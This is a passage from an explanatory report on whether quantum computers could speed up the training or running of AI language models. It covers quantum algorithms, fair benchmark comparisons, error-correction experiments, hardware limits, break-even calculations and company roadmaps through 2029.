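Markidis therefore tested a version that prepares the whole circuit in advance, which gives up the proven memory advantage. In a simulation of matching related DNA sequences, it was 99% accurate with 8,192 samples, about half the number of short DNA fragments in the data, so the method can give useful answers from a rough sketch. But even a smaller problem, with nine qubits and 1,024 samples, needed a circuit with about 398,000 two-qubit gates after Markidis merged repeated rotations. In 2025, Eisert and Preskill estimated that the best machines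 could run fewer than 10,000.

The result shows that quantum computers can have a provable advantage on ordinary data, which many researchers had doubted. It doesn't make language models faster to train, because none of the three tasks is training a neural network.

### Proposals for training large models and running transformers

In 2024, Junyu Liu and colleagues proposed a quantum algorithm for gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Its running time grows with the square of the number of training steps but only with a power of the logarithm of the number of parameters, whereas conventional training time grows in proportion to both numbers. In theory, the quantum method would therefore help most with very large models that need few steps. But training on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million takes about 940,000 steps, and the square of that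 is nearly a trillion.

The proposal needs an error-corrected quantum computer, small training steps and a sparse model. Training must also be dissipative, meaning small disturbances die away instead of growing. Liu and colleagues checked these conditions on conventional models with 7 million to 103 million parameters. They found a quantum speedup was possible early in training, after they removed most of the parameters. A developer would then have to read out the remaining parameters and continue training on ordinary chips, so the method would at best speed up part of a run.

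Naixu Guo and colleagues (2024) worked out how a quantum computer could carry out the main operations of a transformer, including attention, which determines how much each token influences the others. Their design runs a trained model and outputs a quantum state, which suits inference because the user needs only one token at a time. It assumes that the computer can already query the weights and the input in quantum form, but loading the weights is the difficult part. The speed also depends on the sizes of the numbers in the trained matrices.

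Kerenidis mentions a smaller kind of quantum transformer for images. Researchers have run circuits from the same family on real hardware with up to 32 qubits. These experiments show that the circuits work, but not that they would outperform a conventional transformer of useful size.

### Fair comparisons with conventional models

Even without a speedup, a quantum model could be worth using if it learned better from the same data. Joseph Bowles, Shahnawaz Ahmed and Maria Schuld tested this in 2024 with 12 quantum models and 160 datasets. Conventional models with standard settings generally did better. Removing entanglement, a distinctly quantum resource, often left the quantum models just as good or improved them, so in those cases what they learned didn't depend on it.

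*Matched but Not Better* (Siraj, Habib and Ruban, November 2026) reported a similar test on six medical datasets, each covering between 297 and 2,000 people. The researchers compared how well two quantum models and five conventional ones predicted outcomes such as diabetes or death from heart failure. They tuned every model and gave each one the same four numbers per person.

They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random person from one class above a random person from the other. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Averaged over the six datasets, one quantum model scored 0.006 below a conventional model of the same type, and the other scored 0.007 below the best conventional model. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. On one dataset, the first quantum model did clearly worse than the best conventional one, by 0.076. Removing entanglement again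 made no difference.

These results came from exact simulations of four qubits. When Siraj and colleagues simulated noise and limited each measurement to 1,024 runs, the first model's score fell by 0.054, mostly because of the run limit. Badly chosen settings reduced the score to near 0.5, so a careless test could make either side look much better than it is.

The choice of conventional model for comparison can have the same effect. Pere tested quantum models on 27 datasets. One family of these models won 17% of comparisons against logistic regression, a simple conventional method, but only 1% against the best of six conventional models. Pere also built a dataset with a hidden quantum structure. A measurement designed for that structure had a large advantage, but general-purpose quantum models that had to learn the structure did little better than chance.

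These tests are good evidence against current claims that small quantum models learn better from ordinary data. They are weaker evidence about large quantum computers, because a laptop can simulate four qubits and any advantage would have to appear at sizes no one can simulate. Quantum models have a better record on quantum data. Chang and Cerezo report that these models have measurably improved how experiments extract information from quantum systems, but this does little to improve chatbots.

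### The steps of training a language model

The table goes through the work of training a language model and gives the best quantum speedup known for each step.

| Step | Best known quantum speedup | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the text | None | Every token has to enter the computer |
| Multiplying by the weight matrices | None for dense matrices when the full result is needed | The result is as large as the matrices involved |
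| Attention | Polynomial, if few pairs of tokens matter | The token data have to be in a QRAM |
| Estimating the average loss | Quadratic | The whole model has to run on the quantum computer |
| Finding the slopes | Exponential over testing parameters one by one, but none over a backward pass | The conventional method is already cheap |
| Updating the parameters | None | Each parameter needs its own change |
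| Finding rare successes in reinforcement learning | Quadratic | The model and the answer checker have to run on the quantum computer |

Most of the computation in AI systems is matrix multiplication. Nobody has proved that a quantum computer can't do it faster, but when a developer needs every entry of the result, the time it takes to write them out limits any speedup. Quantum algorithms do better when most of the entries are zero or when a short summary of the result is enough.

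Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. If only a few comparisons matter, a quantum search can find them in fewer steps. But developers also have several ways to skip unimportant comparisons on conventional hardware, which makes the quantum advantage smaller.

Estimating the slopes is an example of a real quantum speedup that doesn't help AI. In 2005, Stephen Jordan showed that a quantum computer can estimate the slopes for all of a function's parameters by evaluating the function once. Testing each parameter separately would take a trillion evaluations for a model with a trillion parameters. But a conventional backward pass finds all the slopes with about as much computation as two evaluations, and Jordan's method would need at least a trillion qubits to hold the answers.

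Reinforcement learning is a better match because it depends on finding successful attempts, which a program can often check. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, a conventional system needs about 10,000 tries to find it, while a quantum search needs roughly 100 rounds. Each round would have to run the entire language model and the checker on error-corrected qubits, and the search would save time only if a round took less than about 100 times as long as a conventional attempt.

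## Whether quantum hardware can be fast and large enough

Whether a quantum speedup, such as quantum search, saves time in practice depends on how fast a real machine performs each error-corrected operation and how many qubits are left for the calculation after error correction.

### How error correction works

An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. If each copy has a 1% chance of flipping, the vote is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, because at least two copies have to flip.

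An unknown quantum state cannot be copied, and reading the qubits to compare them would destroy the superposition. Engineers instead spread the state of one logical qubit over many entangled data qubits. They then measure extra check qubits, which show whether groups of neighbouring data qubits agree without revealing their values. In a row of three qubits, one check compares the first with the second, and another compares the second with the third. If both show a mismatch, the middle qubit has probably flipped. Errors can also reverse the sign of an amplitude, so a full code needs a second set of checks.

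The computer repeats the checks in cycles because new errors keep appearing and the checks are sometimes wrong. A mismatch that lasts only one cycle probably came from a bad measurement, while one that persists suggests that a data qubit changed. A conventional processor called the decoder works out the most likely errors from the record of these checks. It usually corrects the final result in software instead of changing the qubits.

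Each added qubit is also one more part that can fail, so redundancy helps only if the parts are good enough. The introductory guide *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) calls the dividing line the threshold and describes encoding above it as self-defeating. Below it, the logical error rate per cycle is roughly proportional to

(*p* / *p*₀)^((*d*+1)/2)

where *p* is the physical error rate, *p*₀ is the threshold and *d* is the code's distance, the smallest number of errors that can change the logical qubit without any check detecting it. Each increase of *d* by 2 therefore divides the logical error rate by *p*₀/*p*, a factor physicists call Λ (lambda). With a threshold of 1%, physical errors of 0.5% give a Λ of 2, and errors of 0.1% give a Λ of 10.

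The surface code is the best-studied design for chips with qubits in a grid. Simulations in *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) put its error threshold between about 0.5% and 1.1% per gate. One logical qubit at distance *d* takes 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits, which is 17 at distance 3, 49 at distance 5 and 97 at distance 7.

### What Willow showed in 2024

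Google gave the first clear demonstration of a surface code below the threshold in December 2024, with its Willow chip. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) reports that errors fell 2.14-fold with each step in distance. At distance 7, with 101 qubits including four that remove a particular kind of error, the logical qubit had a 0.143% chance of an error per cycle. It lasted 2.4 times as long as the chip's best physical qubit.

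That is still far too unreliable for a long calculation. Each cycle takes 1.1 microseconds, so an error is more likely than not within about half a millisecond. If errors kept falling 2.14-fold per step, an error rate of one in a million would require distance 27 and 1,457 physical qubits per logical qubit. A rate of one in a trillion would require distance 63 and about 7,900 physical qubits per logical qubit.

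Better physical qubits would reduce this overhead. Under the same formula, halving Willow's physical error rate would double Λ and cut the number of qubits needed for an error rate of one in a trillion from about 7,900 to about 2,200.

These extrapolations assume that no new kind of error appears as error rates fall, but one already has. In tests of a simpler code on a 72-qubit chip, bursts of errors hit groups of about 30 qubits roughly once an hour. They kept the error rate from falling below about one in 10 billion, and Google didn't know their cause. About 120 bursts would occur during a five-day calculation on that chip.

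### The machines of late 2026

Eisert and Preskill report two-qubit error rates below 0.5% for all three leading types of quantum computer, approaching 0.1% in some cases, but their speeds differ enormously.

| | Superconducting circuits | Trapped ions | Neutral atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Google's Willow | Quantinuum's Helios | Laser-held array |
| Physical qubits | 105 | 98 | 280 |
| Two-qubit gate | Tens of nanoseconds | About 70 microseconds | Under a microsecond |
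| Main delay | Many qubits lack a direct connection | Moving and cooling ions | Moving and measuring atoms |
| Error correction | One logical qubit, checked for millions of cycles | One logical qubit with a record-low error rate | 48 logical qubits, checked only a few times |

Gate time alone can be a misleading measure of a quantum computer's speed. *Helios* (Ransford, Allman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average two-qubit gate error of 0.079%, but the machine it describes has to bring ions together and cool them before they can interact. With those steps included, one layer of gates on randomly paired qubits takes 55 milliseconds, enough time for Willow to complete 50,000 error-correction cycles.

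In October 2026, Quantinuum claimed a record for error correction on its Helios quantum computer. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which used a colour code. This type of code arranges its error checks differently from a surface code. The logical error rate fell from 550 per million cycles at distance 3 to 38 at distance 5 and 5 at distance 7, about 12-fold per step. Part of the improvement came from laser pulses that return ions to their two qubit states after the ions slip into other states.

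The result comes from the company's own researchers, and the lowest figure is based on only three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 cycles each. Its statistical range is roughly 3 to 9 errors per million. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* gives Willow's comparable figure as 772 per million. Helios is therefore far more accurate per cycle, even at the top of its range, but its cycles are thousands of times slower.

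One logical qubit at distance 7 uses 73 of Helios's 98 qubits, so the machine has no room for a gate between two of them. Press reports of 37 qubits count only the data qubits. At distance 5, Lavasani and colleagues measured about 7 errors per 100,000 logical two-qubit operations, compared with 95 without error correction. Steven Flammia, a physicist who wasn't involved, said it remains to be seen whether error rates stay as low in more complex operations, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity*.

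Quantinuum projects that 100 logical qubits with one error in a trillion would need about 30,000 physical qubits, or 300 per logical qubit. Extending the 12-fold trend gives a code distance of 19 to 21, which requires about 270 to 330 data qubits per logical qubit. The projection therefore seems to count only data qubits. Giving every check its own qubit would nearly double the total, though denser codes could reduce it. In *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026), Quantinuum stored two logical qubits in 20 physical ones, and errors fell 4.5-fold from a smaller version of the code to a larger one.

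*Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how long a calculation a machine can run, which a memory record doesn't show. The team, led from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, includes Quantinuum staff. They ran random circuits of increasing size, each followed by the same operations in reverse so that they knew the right answer. They then recorded the largest size at which the machine still met a fixed standard of accuracy.

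| Machine | Largest circuit, in operations | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Willow | 216 | 20 million |
| IBM's ibm_boston | 204 | 310,000 |
| Helios, physical qubits | 1,504 | 303 |
| Helios, error-corrected | 40 | 4.9 |

Helios did worse on this test with error correction, because error checks used most of its qubits and time. Proctor and colleagues chose a simple code and didn't try to get the best possible score. They expect 20 to 30 logical qubits, made from 1,000 to 5,000 physical ones, to run more than 10,000 operations, which is more than they think machines without error correction are likely to reach.

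Breaking RSA-2048 or calculating an energy for FeMoco would take about 300 million operations on the same scale, roughly 100,000 times more than any machine has managed. Scores have doubled every 1.4 years at Quantinuum and every 2.1 years at IBM. At those rates, machines would reach the target between 2050 and 2070. These trends come from machines without error correction, and growth could be much faster once error correction brings a net benefit.

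### The operations that cost the most

Colour codes and surface codes make some gates on logical qubits fairly easy to perform. But an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of those gates, so a useful quantum program needs others too. An important one is the Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1. Quantum programs use it for arithmetic, including the multiplications that make up most AI work.

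To perform a Toffoli gate on logical qubits, the computer needs qubits prepared in special states called magic states, each of which it can use only once. Spider's Web's *Google dokonał przełomu. Komputery kwantowe właśnie pozbyły się największego problemu* (2026) reports estimates cited by Google that preparing these qubits would take up to 95% of the machine's resources in some designs.

In October 2026, Google published a method in *Science* for making magic states, called cultivation, that uses fewer resources than the standard method, distillation. Distillation combines many poor magic states into a few good ones. Cultivation starts with a single state, checks it repeatedly as it grows into a larger code, and discards it if a check finds an error. The preprint, *Magic state cultivation on a superconducting quantum processor* (Rosenfeld, Gidney and colleagues, 2025), reports that cultivation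 cut errors 40-fold and reached a fidelity of about 99.99%, with 8% of attempts surviving. Exame's *Google reduz erros em etapa-chave da computação quântica* (2026) stresses that the 40-fold gain applies to this step and not to the whole computer.

A fidelity of 99.99% means about one faulty state in 10,000. Breaking RSA-2048 takes about 700 million Toffoli gates, so states of this quality would need further purification. Quantinuum's colour-code experiment didn't include magic states, and Lavasani and colleagues say these are the main part still to be demonstrated.

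### One AI chip against a future quantum computer

Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, compared an Nvidia A100 chip with a quantum computer that might exist decades from now. They assumed that the quantum computer has 10,000 logical qubits, can act on all of them at once, and takes 10 microseconds for each logical gate.

Multiplying two 16-bit decimal numbers on this machine takes about 200 Toffoli gates in a row, or 2 milliseconds. Each multiplier occupies about 470 logical qubits, mostly for making magic states, so the machine has room for 21 multipliers. Together they do about 10,500 multiplications a second. The A100 does 195 trillion multiply-and-add operations a second, about 19 billion times as many.

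The gap is larger for Nvidia's H100. Its 989 trillion operations a second include multiplications and additions as separate operations, so it does about 495 trillion multiply-and-add operations a second, 47 billion times the rate of the imagined quantum computer. A language model with a billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about a billion multiplications per token, so the quantum computer would take more than 26 hours to produce one token.

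In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020), Babbush, McClean and colleagues make assumptions that favour the quantum computer. They estimate that one error-corrected Toffoli gate takes 170 microseconds on superconducting qubits and about 17 milliseconds on trapped ions. According to *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the report of a US workshop, quantum machines are unlikely to overtake conventional ones in operations per second. Any quantum advantage therefore has to come from needing fewer operations.

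### How long a speedup takes to pay off

Suppose that a quantum computer solves a problem in *M* steps and a conventional one needs *M*² steps, which is a quadratic speedup. The conventional computer finishes small problems first because its steps are so much shorter. The two take equally long when *M* equals the ratio of their speeds. For a speedup of degree *k*, where the conventional computer needs *M*ᵏ steps, the break-even time is

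*T* = *t*_q × (*t*_q / *t*_c)^(1/(*k*−1))

where *t*_q and *t*_c are the times for one quantum step and one conventional step.

Suppose a conventional chip performs 10¹⁵ steps a second, about the speed of an H100, and a quantum computer performs 1,000. A rate of 1,000 is a reasonable figure between Babbush and colleagues' estimates for Toffoli gates run one after another, which are about 5,900 a second for superconducting qubits and about 60 for trapped ions. The conventional chip then performs 10¹² times as many steps a second, so a quadratic speedup breaks even after 10¹² quantum steps, which take a billion seconds, or about 32 years.

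A quartic speedup, where the conventional computer needs *M*⁴ steps, breaks even after only 10,000 quantum steps, which take 10 seconds. The table also compares the quantum computer with a data centre of 100,000 chips that share the work perfectly, first at the same quantum speed and then with quantum steps 1,000 times faster.

| Speedup | Against one chip | Against 100,000 chips | Against 100,000 chips, with quantum steps 1,000 times faster |
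|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 32 years | 3 million years | 3 years |
| Cubic | 17 minutes | 4 days | 10 seconds |
| Quartic | 10 seconds | 8 minutes | 0.05 seconds |

Babbush and colleagues at Google derived this formula and reached the same conclusion with more careful estimates. For a very simple task that takes 100 Toffoli gates on a quantum computer and 33 nanoseconds on one ordinary processor core, a quadratic speedup breaks even after 2.4 hours against one core and about a year against 3,000 cores. For a realistic optimisation problem, breaking even takes 320 days against one core and 880 years if parallel computing makes the conventional side 1,000 times faster. A quartic speedup on the same problem would break even within five hours, even if parallel computing made the conventional side a million times faster.

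Buying more quantum computers helps less than buying more chips. Splitting a search among 100 chips makes it 100 times faster. Splitting it among 100 quantum computers makes it only 10 times faster, because each computer searches a hundredth of the possibilities, and the time a quantum search takes is proportional to the square root of the number of possibilities.

Faster gates help much more, because the break-even time for a quadratic speedup grows with the square of *t*_q. Making quantum steps 1,000 times faster would cut the break-even time against one chip from 32 years to 17 minutes. But Babbush and colleagues estimate that making many magic states at once could speed up Toffoli gates only 10- to 100-fold, and would require many more qubits. They think a 1,000-fold gain would probably take a breakthrough. *Quantum algorithm for credit valuation adjustments* (2021), a study of a finance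 problem, used a more efficient circuit and reached a less pessimistic estimate, but also found that a quadratic speedup was unlikely to give a practical advantage on a modest error-corrected machine.

For AI, each step of a quantum search would have to run an entire model. Hoefler and colleagues calculated how much arithmetic a step could contain if the quantum computer had to beat a purpose-built conventional chip within a million seconds, or about 12 days. A quadratic speedup allows only 0.2 multiplications per step. A quartic speedup allows 2.8 million, but a billion-parameter model needs about 350 times as many to produce one token.

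The main objection is that these figures assume the conventional chip can do all the arithmetic in a step in parallel. If every operation had to wait for the one before, the chip would be about 100,000 times slower. Even then, Hoefler and colleagues find that a quadratic speedup would allow only several thousand multiplications per step. Language models write one token at a time, but the arithmetic within each token is highly parallel.

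Improvements in conventional chips also raise the break-even point, which is a serious problem for small quantum speedups but barely matters for large ones. Nvidia rates the H100 at about three times as many 16-bit operations a second as the A100, released two years earlier. If conventional chips became 10 times faster by 2035, a quadratic speedup would take 320 years to break even instead of 32, while a quartic one would take about 22 seconds instead of 10.

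### What companies promise for 2027 to 2030

Several companies plan much larger machines by the end of the decade. All the figures in the table are company targets, and the older ones may have changed.

| Company | Target |
|---|---|
| IonQ | 256 physical qubits with customers in 2027, and 10,000 on sale in 2028 |
| PsiQuantum | A machine on the scale of a million physical qubits in Brisbane by the end of 2027 (announced in 2024) |
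| IBM | 200 logical qubits running 100 million operations in 2029 (announced in 2025) |
| Quantinuum | Apollo, a universal fault-tolerant computer, by 2029 |
| Google | A useful error-corrected computer by 2029 (announced in 2021) |

Companies have a mixed record of meeting such targets. IBM kept to the qubit counts in its 2020 roadmap and presented a chip with 1,121 qubits in December 2023. But the IBM machine that Proctor and colleagues tested as one of the most advanced in 2026 has only 156 qubits, because IBM shifted its focus from the number of qubits to their quality. IonQ now plans to deliver both of its machines to customers about a year later than it previously scheduled.

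Quantinuum's type of machine grew from 6 qubits to 98 in five years, doubling about every 15 months. At that pace, it would reach 30,000 physical qubits around 2036. Apollo may need fewer, but building a machine with 100 very reliable logical qubits by 2029 would require much faster growth, much denser error-correcting codes, or both. Proctor and colleagues calculate that progress would have to become four times as fast as its historical rate to meet roadmaps for major scientific uses in the early 2030s.

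If the companies succeed, the new machines could do valuable science. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) forecasts the first practical advantages at a million to a billion operations, in specific physics simulations and in generating certified random numbers. IBM's 100 million operations fall within this range. The plan puts broader uses, including quantum chemistry and code-breaking, at a billion to a trillion.

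The IBM machine would be far too small for AI. Even if all 100 million of its operations were Toffoli gates, it could do only 500,000 multiplications of 16-bit numbers, which is 1/2,000 of what the billion-parameter model needs for one token.

### Why code-breaking got easier and AI did not

The estimated number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell from 20 million in 2019 to under a million in 2025, with no change in the assumed gate errors or speed. But the estimated running time rose from eight hours to about five days.

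Much of that reduction came from letting the calculation run longer. The 2019 design used 160 million qubit-hours and the 2025 design uses up to 120 million, only about a quarter less. A longer run is acceptable for code-breaking because an attacker can wait five days for a valuable key, but it makes speed more important. Even a version of Helios large enough to run the five-day calculation would take about 16 years at the 4.9 operations a second that Proctor and colleagues measured on the error-corrected machine.

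Similar savings wouldn't do the same for AI. Shor's algorithm for factoring already has an exponential speedup, and both its 2,048-bit input and its answer are short. It needs only a sufficiently large and reliable machine, so every reduction in overhead brings code-breaking closer. The main calculations in AI have no comparable speedup. Even if a 20-fold saving in qubits went entirely into more multipliers, one H100 would still do more than two billion times as many multiplications a second as Hoefler and colleagues' hypothetical quantum computer.

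A better algorithm could change this far more than a bigger machine could. It would have to give at least a cubic speedup on a compute-intensive part of training or inference, need little input data, and return a short answer. If researchers found one, the machines planned for around 2029 might be large enough to test it on small models. Falling overheads would then matter as much for AI as they do for code-breaking.
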